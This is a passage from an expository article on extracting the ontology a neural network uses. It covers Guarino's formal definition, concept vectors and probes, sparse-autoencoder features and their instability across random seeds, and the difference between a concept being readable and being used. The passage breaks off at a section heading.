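# Extracting the ontology a neural network uses: concepts, relations and assumptions

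## What an ontology is, and what extracting one from a network involves

In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of a domain that lists the kinds of thing in it, the relations that can hold between them, and the rules that specify what each term means. Biologists, engineers and software designers write ontologies by hand so that people and programs that share data also share the meaning of the terms. A neural network, the kind of program behind current image classifiers and chatbots, comes with no such description. Developers train it on examples, and whatever it has learned about cats, or about one thing being to the left of another, is stored in millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Extracting the network's ontology means working out which kinds of thing it distinguishes, which relations it tracks and which rules it applies to both, and writing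 the result down in a form that people can check.

Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) set out the task in this form in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, for practical reasons. A vision network can reach correct answers through irrelevant features of its training pictures, such as the usual background of an object. As long as the network's knowledge stays opaque, nobody can verify its safety properties or compare its knowledge with existing large, hand-built ontologies.

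### Guarino's definition

The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. Computer scientists use it more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, they ask what a program must assume exists in a domain for a given computational purpose, and they leave open whether those things ultimately exist.

Keser and colleagues take their definition from the Italian computer scientist Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*. An ontology in his sense is an engineering artifact with two parts: a vocabulary, and a set of explicit assumptions about what the words in the vocabulary mean. The assumptions usually take the form of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every", "some", "if" and "not". The words appear in those sentences as predicates. A one-place predicate, true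 or false of a single thing, is a concept. A two-place predicate, true or false of a pair of things, is a relation. As Keser and colleagues write it, an ontology is a pair

(V, A), where V = C ∪ R.

C is the set of concepts, R is the set of relations, V is the vocabulary that holds both, and A is the set of logical statements that constrain them.

A small ontology for pictures of four animals could look like this, with "∀x" for "for every x", "→" for "if … then" and "¬" for "not":

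- Concepts (C): Frog, Cat, Dog, Horse, Amphibian, Mammal, Animal.
- Relation (R): LeftOf(x, y), true when x stands to the left of y in the picture.
- Simple assumption (in A): ∀x (Cat(x) → Mammal(x)). Every cat is a mammal.
- Complex assumption (in A): ∀x ∀y (LeftOf(x, y) → ¬LeftOf(y, x)). If one thing is to the left of another, the other is not to the left of it.

A simple assumption states how two concepts are related, mainly that one includes the other. All other assumptions in A are complex. Guarino notes that the simplest kind of ontology is just a hierarchy of concepts, each inside a broader one, and that richer ontologies add axioms.

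An ontology contains only what stays true from one state of affairs to the next. Particular facts, such as that this picture has a cat in it or that the cat is to the left of the dog, belong to what Guarino calls the core knowledge base, which changes with the state of affairs. This distinction applies fairly well to networks. An investigator can learn about one photograph from the numbers a network computes for it, but the ontology has to be something that persists across photographs.

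Guarino also insists that a relation is more than a list of the pairs for which it happens to hold. In his example of toy blocks on a table, today's arrangement gives a list of which block is above which, but the meaning of "above" is whatever yields the right list for every arrangement. Formally, he treats such a relation as a function from possible states of the world to sets of pairs. This distinction matters for extraction. Suppose that something inside a network responds to every cat in a test collection and to nothing else. If every cat in the collection lies on a sofa, and no other furry thing does, it may stand for either "cat" or "furry thing on a sofa". Telling which would require pictures from outside the collection that fit only one of the two descriptions.

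Part of the definition is harder to apply to a network. In its strictest version, Guarino's ontology is a logical theory that accounts for the *intended* meaning of a vocabulary, and a community of users supplies the intention. Nobody intended the meanings inside a trained network, and none of its assumptions is explicit until an investigator writes it down. A good ontology of a network is therefore one that describes what the network does, rather than one that captures what users agreed on. A human author can also distinguish meaning from fact, treating "every cat is a mammal" as part of what "cat" means and "every horse is larger than every frog" as a fact about horses and frogs. Training gives no obvious way to separate the two, so both kinds of regularity are candidates for A.

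### Layers, activations, latent spaces and embeddings

A network receives its input as a list of numbers. For a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the list has 3,072 entries, three per pixel. The network passes the list through a series of layers, each a group of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights and constants in many small steps until the last layer's output comes close to the right answer on the training examples.

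A layer's activation for an input is the list of numbers it produces for that input. If a layer has two neurons that output 0.9 and 0.1 for a photograph of a cat, its activation is the vector (0.9, 0.1), which can be plotted as a point on a plane. That plane is the layer's latent space, the space of all its possible activations. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and their latent spaces have as many dimensions, but the geometry works the same way. Each layer has its own latent space. Early layers tend to encode colours and textures, and later ones shapes and whole objects.

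An embedding is a vector that stands for an input or a concept in a latent space. An investigator can get one for the concept "cat" by averaging the activations for many cat photographs. Some networks can produce one more quickly from a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". This works in OpenAI's CLIP, which Keser and colleagues studied, because CLIP takes both pictures and text, and its developers trained it to place a picture and its caption close together.

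Closeness in a latent space has a precise meaning. A common measure is the cosine distance between two vectors a and b,

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. If cat has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), dog (0.8, 0.2) and frog (0.1, 0.9), then the distance from cat to dog is about 0.01 and from cat to frog about 0.78. The working hypothesis of much research in this area is that such distances follow similarity of meaning. The evidence that Keser and colleagues cite includes arithmetic on embeddings: in language models the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the step from "woman" to "man", and in an image network the vectors for "green" and "wood" add up to something near "tree". They call the hypothesis very strong, and say that nothing guarantees it.

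Individual neurons usually don't stand for single concepts, so an investigator can't read the concepts off one by one. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) explains that representations in networks are often entangled and distributed, meaning that a single neuron takes part in many concepts and a single concept is spread over many neurons. That is why the literature speaks of extracting concepts.

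### The four steps

With these terms in place, the proposal of Keser and colleagues is short. To find the ontology that a network uses, an investigator has to

1. find the concepts, and the embeddings that stand for them;
2. find the relations that can hold between things, when the things appear as vectors in a latent space;
3. find the simple assumptions, which state how concepts are related to one another;
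4. find all further assumptions that the network applies.

For the four animals, the first step would establish that something in the network corresponds to Frog, Cat, Dog and Horse, and perhaps to broader concepts nobody asked about, such as Mammal. The second would test whether the vectors for two animals in one picture determine which of them is on the left. The third would place Cat inside Mammal, and the fourth would find rules, such as the rule that two things can't each be to the left of the other.

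Later steps depend on earlier ones, because a rule can only use words that the vocabulary contains. If the investigator has found Cat, Dog and Horse but missed Mammal, they will describe a rule that the network applies to mammals as a rule about "cats or dogs or horses". That version is clumsier, and it is wrong because it leaves out other mammals, such as cows. It is a separate and stronger claim that the investigator must finish the early steps before explaining anything a network has learned.

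Each layer of a network has its own latent space, and a vector in the third layer is not the same sort of object as a vector in the ninth; the two may not even have the same number of entries. The steps as listed do not distinguish between layers, so Keser and colleagues split the vocabulary by layer. They write L(v) for "the vector v lies in the latent space of layer L", and they stipulate that a concept of layer i is false of every vector outside that layer (¬Lᵢ(v) ⇒ ¬C(v)). "Cat" becomes a separate predicate for each layer that encodes it. Assumptions also fall into two kinds, those within one latent space and those that connect two. The table lists the resulting tasks, with illustrative examples, and Keser and colleagues' 2024 assessment of how far methods had come.

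| Task | Example | State of methods in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts does a given layer encode? | An early layer separates green from brown; a late one separates frog from cat | "Somewhat" solved |
| Which assumptions hold among concepts in the same layer? | In a late layer, every cat is a mammal | General similarity only |
| Which assumptions hold between different layers? | Smooth green texture in an early layer counts towards frog in a late one | Sensitivity only: how far a change in the earlier concept alters the later one |

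They give no separate layer-wise version of the second step, relations between things. Their own method clusters embeddings and then searches for names for the clusters. It works on the middle row, where it adds statements that one class includes another.

A similarity score can show that a network places cats near dogs, but not how they are alike. Statements of inclusion specify the similarity. For example, "cats and dogs are both mammals" combines "every cat is a mammal" and "every dog is a mammal". Such statements can also express differences: "cats differ from frogs in being mammals" combines "every cat is a mammal" with "not every frog is a mammal".

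### Why "a cat is an animal" counts as an assumption

Under the definition (V, A), a statement that one concept is a kind of another belongs in A, although people who build ontologies often call "is a kind of" a relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "is a" as a common relationship alongside "has a" and "is located at", and Keser and colleagues themselves sometimes speak of superclass relations.

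"Is a" is an assumption, not a relation in R, because relations in R take individual things as their arguments. LeftOf(x, y), for example, holds or fails for a particular cat and a particular dog. "A cat is an animal" mentions no individual thing. It means ∀x (Cat(x) → Animal(x)), a complete sentence with no arguments left to fill in, which constrains the two concepts for every x. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) use the terms this way in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, where similarity is their example of a relation between instances and "is a" is an assumption on concepts.

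One can still turn the sentence into a relation by treating each concept as the set of things it is true of. IsSuperclassOf(Animal, Cat) then holds exactly when the sentence is true. This relation is between concepts, one level above relations between individual things. Embeddings blur the two levels further. Once the concept "cat" has a vector in the same latent space as the activations for individual cats, any relation defined on vectors also applies to it. IsSimilarTo(cat, dog) then makes sense, even though similarity started out as a relation between single inputs.

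The distinction affects how one tests a claim. Testing whether a network represents LeftOf requires pairs of things, some in the right order and some in the wrong one. Testing whether the network treats every cat as an animal means looking for a counterexample, an input it treats as a cat but not as an animal. A small distance between two embeddings settles neither question. Similarity, as Keser and colleagues define it, is symmetric, but the inclusion of one class in another is not, so any method that reads a class hierarchy from distances has to get the direction from somewhere else.

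### A wrong ontology over the right animals

Keser and colleagues illustrate what is at stake with two hierarchies over frog, cat, dog and horse. One divides the animals by biology, mammals against amphibians. The other divides them by the background of the picture. They name "indoor" as something that a network might take cats and dogs to have in common. Filling in the rest for illustration, the two sets of simple assumptions might read:

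| Leaf concept | Split by biology | Split by background |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | every cat is a mammal | every cat is an indoor thing |
| Dog | every dog is a mammal | every dog is an indoor thing |
| Horse | every horse is a mammal | every horse is an outdoor thing |
| Frog | every frog is an amphibian | every frog is an outdoor thing |

The most specific concepts, called leaf concepts because they sit at the ends of the tree, are the same in both hierarchies. On ordinary photographs of cats on sofas and horses in fields, a network using either scheme could label every animal correctly, so its accuracy would not reveal which one it uses. The difference can show when the network sees a horse in a living room or an animal it has never met. Both schemes would group a rabbit on a carpet with the cats, the first because it is a mammal and the second because of the carpet. If the rabbit were in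 a meadow, only the first scheme would still group it with the cats. Keser and colleagues call the second hierarchy a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's posture.

Training on captions may not fix this. The same authors point out that things that appear in similar pictures also appear in similar sentences, so the text can reinforce a grouping by scene. They expect cat and dog to come out as similar partly because both are often indoors.

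The background hierarchy describes animals poorly, but if a network does sort them by background, it describes that network correctly. A method that returned the biological tree for such a network would have failed. Faithfulness is how closely the extracted description matches what the network does, and plausibility is how closely it matches what people would expect. The point of extraction is to find out when the two diverge. Schwalbe and colleagues give a more troubling example than frogs and horses, in which a model could group man and woman mainly by hair and not under person.

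The choice of names can hide such a divergence. The 2024 method labels each group from a deliberately broad list of candidates, so {cat, dog} could be labelled "indoor" as well as "mammal". The paper describes a trade-off in which a narrower list gives a stricter sense of "is a kind of" and a broader one stays closer to what the network learned. If the list had contained only zoological names, a cluster that the network had formed by background would still have received a zoological label.

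### Neighbouring tasks

Someone who wants an ontology of farm animals can ask a language model to write one. The model will draw on whatever it has absorbed of how experts classify animals. Its answer is good evidence of what it can put into words, but much weaker evidence of how its layers group things when it does some other job, since a system can produce the textbook taxonomy on request and sort by other features the rest of the time. Keser and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parent classes in an existing tree of ten everyday categories, then tested a different network, CLIP, against those names.

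That test checks a network against an ontology that someone supplies, which is a different task from extraction. Schwalbe and colleagues distinguish the question "Is a given hierarchy encoded?" from the question of which hierarchy the encoder induces. A check can confirm or reject the biological tree for the four animals, but it won't find the background tree unless someone supplies that one too. The difference is one of degree, however, because extraction also depends on human choices. Both the 2024 and the 2026 method start from leaf concepts that people chose and name the parents from a stock of human words, so a grouping that has no word gets the nearest one available.

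The phrase "ontological commitment" in the title of the 2024 paper could be confused with the philosophical term. Keser and colleagues mean the concepts, relations and assumptions that a model uses. Guarino meant something narrower, the assignment of meanings to the words of a formal language. Most philosophers would think first of W. V. Quine, whose 1948 *On What There Is* reduced the problem of ontology to the question "What is there?" By his criterion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* explains it, a theory is committed to the things that must exist for it to be true. For example, a theory that contains the sentence "there is an x such that x is an electron" is committed to electrons.

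A class hierarchy does not commit a theory to the existence of anything in it. "Every cat is an animal" is an if-then statement, and it would remain true in a world without cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which one can write that every unicorn has a horn without making the mistake of writing that there is a unicorn. The first two steps of extraction recover something closer to what Quine called a theory's ideology, the range of ideas it can express, which he distinguished from its ontology in *Ontology and Ideology* (1951). Two theories of the real numbers can agree on what exists and still differ in ideology, if only one of them can express "x is a whole number". In the same way, two networks can process the same photographs of animals while only one of them has a concept of mammal.

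Quine's criterion applies to sentences, preferably in first-order logic, and a network contains no sentences. To find a network's ontological commitments in Quine's sense, one would first have to extract its assumptions as sentences, then look for those that begin with "there is".

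## Concepts: how they are found in a network, and what counts as one

An investigator can look for a network's concepts by taking a human word such as "striped" and searching a latent space for a vector that goes with it, or by splitting the activations into recurring parts and working out what each part stands for. The first method finds only the concepts somebody thought to look for. The second can find concepts nobody expected, but they come without names, and repeating the search may give different ones.

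### From a word to a vector

The best-known method that starts from a word is the concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe how it works. To find a vector for "striped", an investigator

1. collects some pictures with stripes and some without;
2. runs both sets through the network and records one layer's activation for each picture;
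3. trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart;
4. keeps the classifier's weights as the vector for "striped".

A linear classifier computes w · a + b for an activation a and labels the activation "striped" when the total is above zero. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped side. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the activation (2, 1) scores 1 and counts as striped, while (0.5, 0.5) scores −0.3 and does not. Researchers call any small model that predicts a concept from activations a probe. Some probes, known as mapping networks, are themselves small neural networks.

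The vector also gives a measure of how much the concept matters for a particular answer. Let h(a) be the network's score for "zebra" when the chosen layer has activation a, and let v be the concept vector scaled to length 1. A tiny step along v changes the score at the rate

S(a) = ∇h(a) · v,

which is the directional derivative of h along v. The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score changes with each entry of a. If the gradient at (2, 1) is (3, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, so slightly more "striped" makes "zebra" more likely. The full test, called TCAV, repeats the calculation for many zebra pictures and reports how often S is positive.

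The vector depends on both the striped and the unstriped pictures. If the unstriped pictures all happen to show rooms, the classifier may learn "outdoors" instead of "striped". Lee and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this by averaging the activations of only the positive examples, the same method that produced the "cat" embedding earlier. But the average also keeps anything else those examples share. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

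### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that an investigator trains on the activations of the first. It holds a large dictionary of directions in the latent space and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard equations. An encoder turns the activation x into a list of strengths f, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂:

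f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The function σ turns negative strengths into zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary item, or feature, and the matching entry of f is its strength on this input. In the classic version, training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, equal to λ times the total strength.

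Suppose that a layer has three neurons and produces the activation (2.0, 0.6, 0.9). The dictionary has five features, two of which point along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Call them "furry" and "indoor". Then

2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0, 0.6, 0.8),

which misses the last entry by 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.01 for the error plus 1.5 for the strengths, or 1.51. The other three features could be one for each neuron. Using those would rebuild the activation exactly, with strengths 2.0, 0.6 and 0.9, but the penalty would be 1.75. Training therefore favours the description in two features, "furry 2, indoor 1", over the exact one in three.

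As a side effect, the penalty rewards understating the strengths. Lowering "furry" from 2 to 1.75 adds about 0.06 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.125. Many newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each input, a design called TopK. In practice, k is often a few dozen, while the dictionary holds thousands of features. Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

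The loss has no term for meaning. The method relies on a guess that the most economical way to rewrite a network's activations is in terms of the things the network distinguishes. Names such as "furry" and "indoor" have to come from another source.

### Naming what turns up

The simplest way to name a neuron or a feature is to look at the inputs that activate it and guess what they have in common. Concept Induction replaces the guess with a search through an ontology. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchen, street and bedroom. They examined the 64 neurons of its last hidden layer one at a time.

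For each neuron, the investigators formed a positive set P of images that drove it to at least 80% of its maximum, and a negative set N of images that drove it to at most 20%. Human annotators had already listed the objects in each image, and the investigators matched those objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia. A program then searched for a logical description E that is true of every image in P and false of every image in N. When no description was perfect, it looked for one with high coverage, the fraction of images in P and N that E classifies correctly. A description can be one class or several joined by "and", as in Footboard(x) ∧ Chain(x).

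In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge*, Dalal defends the size of the hierarchy by arguing that no evidence shows that categories chosen by people suit what a network has learned. However, people also chose every class in this hierarchy, since the classes come from Wikipedia's editors.

The search returned the label "crosswalk" for neuron 1. The investigators collected new crosswalk pictures from Google Images, and 88.7% of them activated the neuron, compared with 28.9% of the pictures collected for other labels. They counted a label as confirmed if more than 80% of its new pictures activated the neuron, and 20 neurons had confirmed labels. On a further batch of pictures, all of these neurons except one labelled "building" responded significantly more strongly to pictures of their own label than to pictures of the others.

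Those figures exclude the labels that failed. Of the 64 neurons, 50 responded to at least one image, and 30 of those received a label that new pictures did not confirm. Nearly all of the 30 had coverage above 0.98. One neuron was labelled "paper towels and jar" with coverage of 0.999, but none of 87 new pictures activated it. The label fitted the sample almost perfectly but was wrong about the neuron, a danger that Guarino's account of meaning implies.

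Dalal and colleagues compared their method, Concept Induction, with two other ways of naming neurons. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match images to 20,000 common English words, produced confirmed labels for 8 neurons. GPT-4, given lists of the objects in the two sets of images, produced confirmed labels for 27, more than Concept Induction did. They still prefer Concept Induction because it produced more distinct labels and because a person can trace each one back through the logic. Many of GPT-4's labels were broad scenes such as "kitchen" and "bedroom", which are also categories the network was trained to output.

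Even a confirmed label can be a poor description of a neuron. Every new picture of a road activated the neuron labelled "road", but so did 74% of the other pictures. Groups of neurons gave better results. Neuron 22, one of four that responded to skyscrapers, responded to 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of the rest. All four together responded to 81% of skyscraper pictures and only 13% of the rest. Counting only activations above a fifth of each neuron's maximum reduced the 13% to less than 1%.

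That result suggests that the layer holds concepts in combinations of neurons. The probes that Dalal and colleagues trained on all 64 neurons at once also suggest this. They averaged about 92% accuracy across 69 concepts, including some whose labels had not been confirmed for any single neuron. However, some of that accuracy may come from detecting things that often appear with a concept, since a probe for "toaster" can do well by detecting kitchens.

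### Is there one definite set?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would list the concepts a network really has. Leask and colleagues split this hope into three conditions and tested them. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members breaks down into others).

One test of completeness is to add features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same layer. If a feature improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information. In GPT-2, features mostly improved the reconstruction when their cosine similarity to the nearest feature in the smaller dictionary was below about 0.7, and mostly worsened it when the similarity was higher. By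 that criterion, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". New features also appeared at each later doubling, up to 12,288.

To test whether features are atomic, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's 49,152 features. The second autoencoder reconstructed each feature from a set of 2,304 parts, using about four at a time. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. To check that such lists made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

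The sparsity penalty explains why composites form. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe any coloured shape with two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can give every combination its own feature and describe the same input with one. Because the penalty favours using fewer features per input, it can lead a large autoencoder to learn "blue square" even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

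How much this matters depends on what the list is for. An ontology in Guarino's sense doesn't need atomic concepts. It can contain Blue, Square and BlueSquare, as long as A also contains ∀x (BlueSquare(x) ↔ Blue(x) ∧ Square(x)). The more serious problem is that the autoencoder rather than the network may have introduced BlueSquare. The evidence on atomicity is also incomplete, because the 2,304 parts account for only 55% of the variance in the features they rebuild. The unexplained part of "Einstein" could be specific to Einstein.

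### Changing only the random seed

Uniqueness is easier to test directly. An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, to maximize the average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

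On one layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42% of 32,768 features were shared. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% were shared, but that dictionary was four times as big, and bigger dictionaries generally overlapped less. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single run misses concepts that a person would recognize. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the network truly uses.

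Earlier results suggested the opposite. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that previous work on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common, but it used smaller dictionaries and the older kind of autoencoder, which has a sparsity penalty. Their own tests confirmed that this kind is more stable.

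Two papers from 2026 give more detail. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature, the chance that a similar one appears in another run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues trained three autoencoders at each of three settings of k on Pythia-70m. The papers use different criteria, so the figures in the table are only roughly comparable.

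| Study | Network and dictionary | How many features recur |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 features | 42% shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | 30% shared by two runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features, k = 64 | 52% in at least 95% of other runs; 10% in at most 5% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,192 features | In all three runs: 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, 3% at k = 256 |

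Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features, those that fail to recur, matter less than stable ones. They deleted stable features from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the stable features did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions of the next word. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings (fragments of words) for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Stable features more often tracked phrases and broader groups of meaning.

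To test whether stability might come from the autoencoder alone, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of the copy's features could still score well, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a concept is real, and recurrence is better evidence.

Stability still depends on the kind of autoencoder. On the same layer of GPT-2, an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Even with longer training, on ten billion words and word fragments, about 8% of TopK features were unstable. Raising k made the dictionaries less stable in all three studies. The drop to 3% in the study by Lim and colleagues is partly due to features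 that were hardly ever active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable.

Lim and colleagues also found that an investigator can predict from a single run which features will recur. The best single predictor is crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because every run would have to find the isolated features. They suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that take up space in every run. The matches seem to be real, since matched features were active on the same pieces of text (median correlation 0.90) and second-best matches were not.

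### Concepts that need more than one direction

Runs can also produce different features because what the features represent has no preferred set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features lie in a smaller part of the latent space than stable ones, and that this part recurs from run to run even when the features do not. They reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. Features that each had their own direction recurred in nearly every run, while twenty features that shared a single plane recurred about a quarter of the time. They add that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real network.

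Two runs of an autoencoder can learn different features from the same activations. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted a Llama model's activations for the days of the week and found them in a ring, an arrangement that Engels and colleagues had reported in 2024. A ring lies in a plane, so no single direction can describe it. Since feature strengths can't be negative, an autoencoder could cover the plane with three features 120 degrees apart. A second run could learn three features that point midway between those of the first. Each would be 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no shared features even though both dictionaries described the ring equally well.

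Bhalla and colleagues found similar curved arrangements, which they call manifolds, for ages, temperatures and colours. To test whether the curves affect the network, they moved activations step by step from the centre of one value to the centre of the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's answers changed smoothly. An autoencoder can capture such a curve with a few features that together span it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. In practice, they found a mixture of the two, with some stretches divided too finely and others covered several times. No single feature then corresponds to the concept, so an investigator has to look for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another.

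In vision networks, too, a single vector can be too little to represent a concept. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) fits a separate concept vector to each image and finds that these vectors are distributed in more complex ways than a single cluster around a mean. One concept can contain several sub-concepts, and two concepts can overlap. For instance, a network might represent near and distant cars in separate clusters, but buses and trucks in overlapping ones. The average of the two car clusters may then lie in the empty space between them and match no car the network has processed.

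None of this conflicts with the definition of a concept as a one-place predicate. Such a predicate corresponds to a region of latent space, and a vector is one way to describe that region. A linear probe describes it as everything on one side of a flat boundary. This is sometimes good enough. When Dalal and colleagues let their probes use curved boundaries, the average accuracy for the concepts from Concept Induction stayed at 91.5%. However, they worked on the last layer before the output, where training should make categories easy to separate with a flat boundary. "Wednesday" also fits the definition, because it corresponds to a stretch of the ring. "Day of the week" is a quantity with seven values rather than a one-place predicate, and the order of the days around the ring is a relation among those values.

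The evidence therefore partly supports the original hope. A large share of features recurs across seeds, and those features carry most of the information. For many of the rest, only a plane or a larger subspace recurs, and the investigator's tool determines the axes within it. Most of this work concerns small language models, and the two lowest figures in the table come from the largest network and from the loosest limit on active features, so the stable share could be quite different in other settings.

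### What a list of concepts leaves out

Suppose an investigator finds the same concepts in two networks: Cat, Horse, Frog, Mammal and Indoor, and the probe for each concept works equally well in both. If the first network classifies something as a cat, it also treats it as a mammal. The second does this for cats on sofas but not for cats in fields, which are too rare in the test pictures to lower the Mammal probe's score. A label can have many such exceptions and still be accepted if only 80% of its pictures need to be confirmed.

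The two networks have the same vocabulary V but different assumptions A. "Every cat is a mammal" holds in only one of them, and this difference does not appear in either list. The lists also leave out relations between things. For example, both networks may recognize a cat and a horse in the same photograph, while only one represents which animal is on the left.

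## The difference between encoding a concept and using it

A list of concepts also leaves open whether the network does anything with them. An investigator who reports that a network has the concept "mammal" could mean any of three things:

- The concept is readable: a probe can tell from the activations whether it applies to the input.
- The concept is steerable: changing the part of the activation that stands for it changes the output as expected.
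- The concept is used: when the network runs undisturbed, its output depends on the concept in the way the extracted ontology describes.

A faithful ontology needs concepts that the network uses, but a probe shows only that a concept is readable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) constructs a case where a concept is readable but neither steerable nor used. The example starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the key" gets "is" and "the keys" gets "are". It adds one neuron to a middle layer that outputs a negative number when the subject is masculine ("the man") and a positive number when it is feminine ("the woman"). A probe can read the subject's gender from this neuron perfectly. But the neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly like the original on every sentence, even when the neuron is set to another value.

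### What a probe can learn by itself

A high probe score can even mislead us about what is readable from an activation. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may simply learn the labels. If the activation still identifies the input word, a flexible enough probe with enough data can attach any label to that word, whether or not the network makes the distinction.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They probed ELMo, an early language model. In the real task, the probe had to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so the probe had to memorize the tags word by word.

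| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the largest also learned nearly all of the random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The choice of measure can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

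Control tasks rest on the assumption that the network cannot contain the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. The paper's own probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. It was the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A random tag depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word also make the tag available, in a sense. A good score on the control task is therefore not necessarily due to the probe itself.

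Some results are less open to doubt. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of chance on a two-way task, while the real probes reached at least 99.97% accuracy. But the inert gender neuron would easily pass such a test. Control tasks help establish what can be read from the activations, but finding out what the network uses requires an experiment that changes them.

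### Swapping part of an activation

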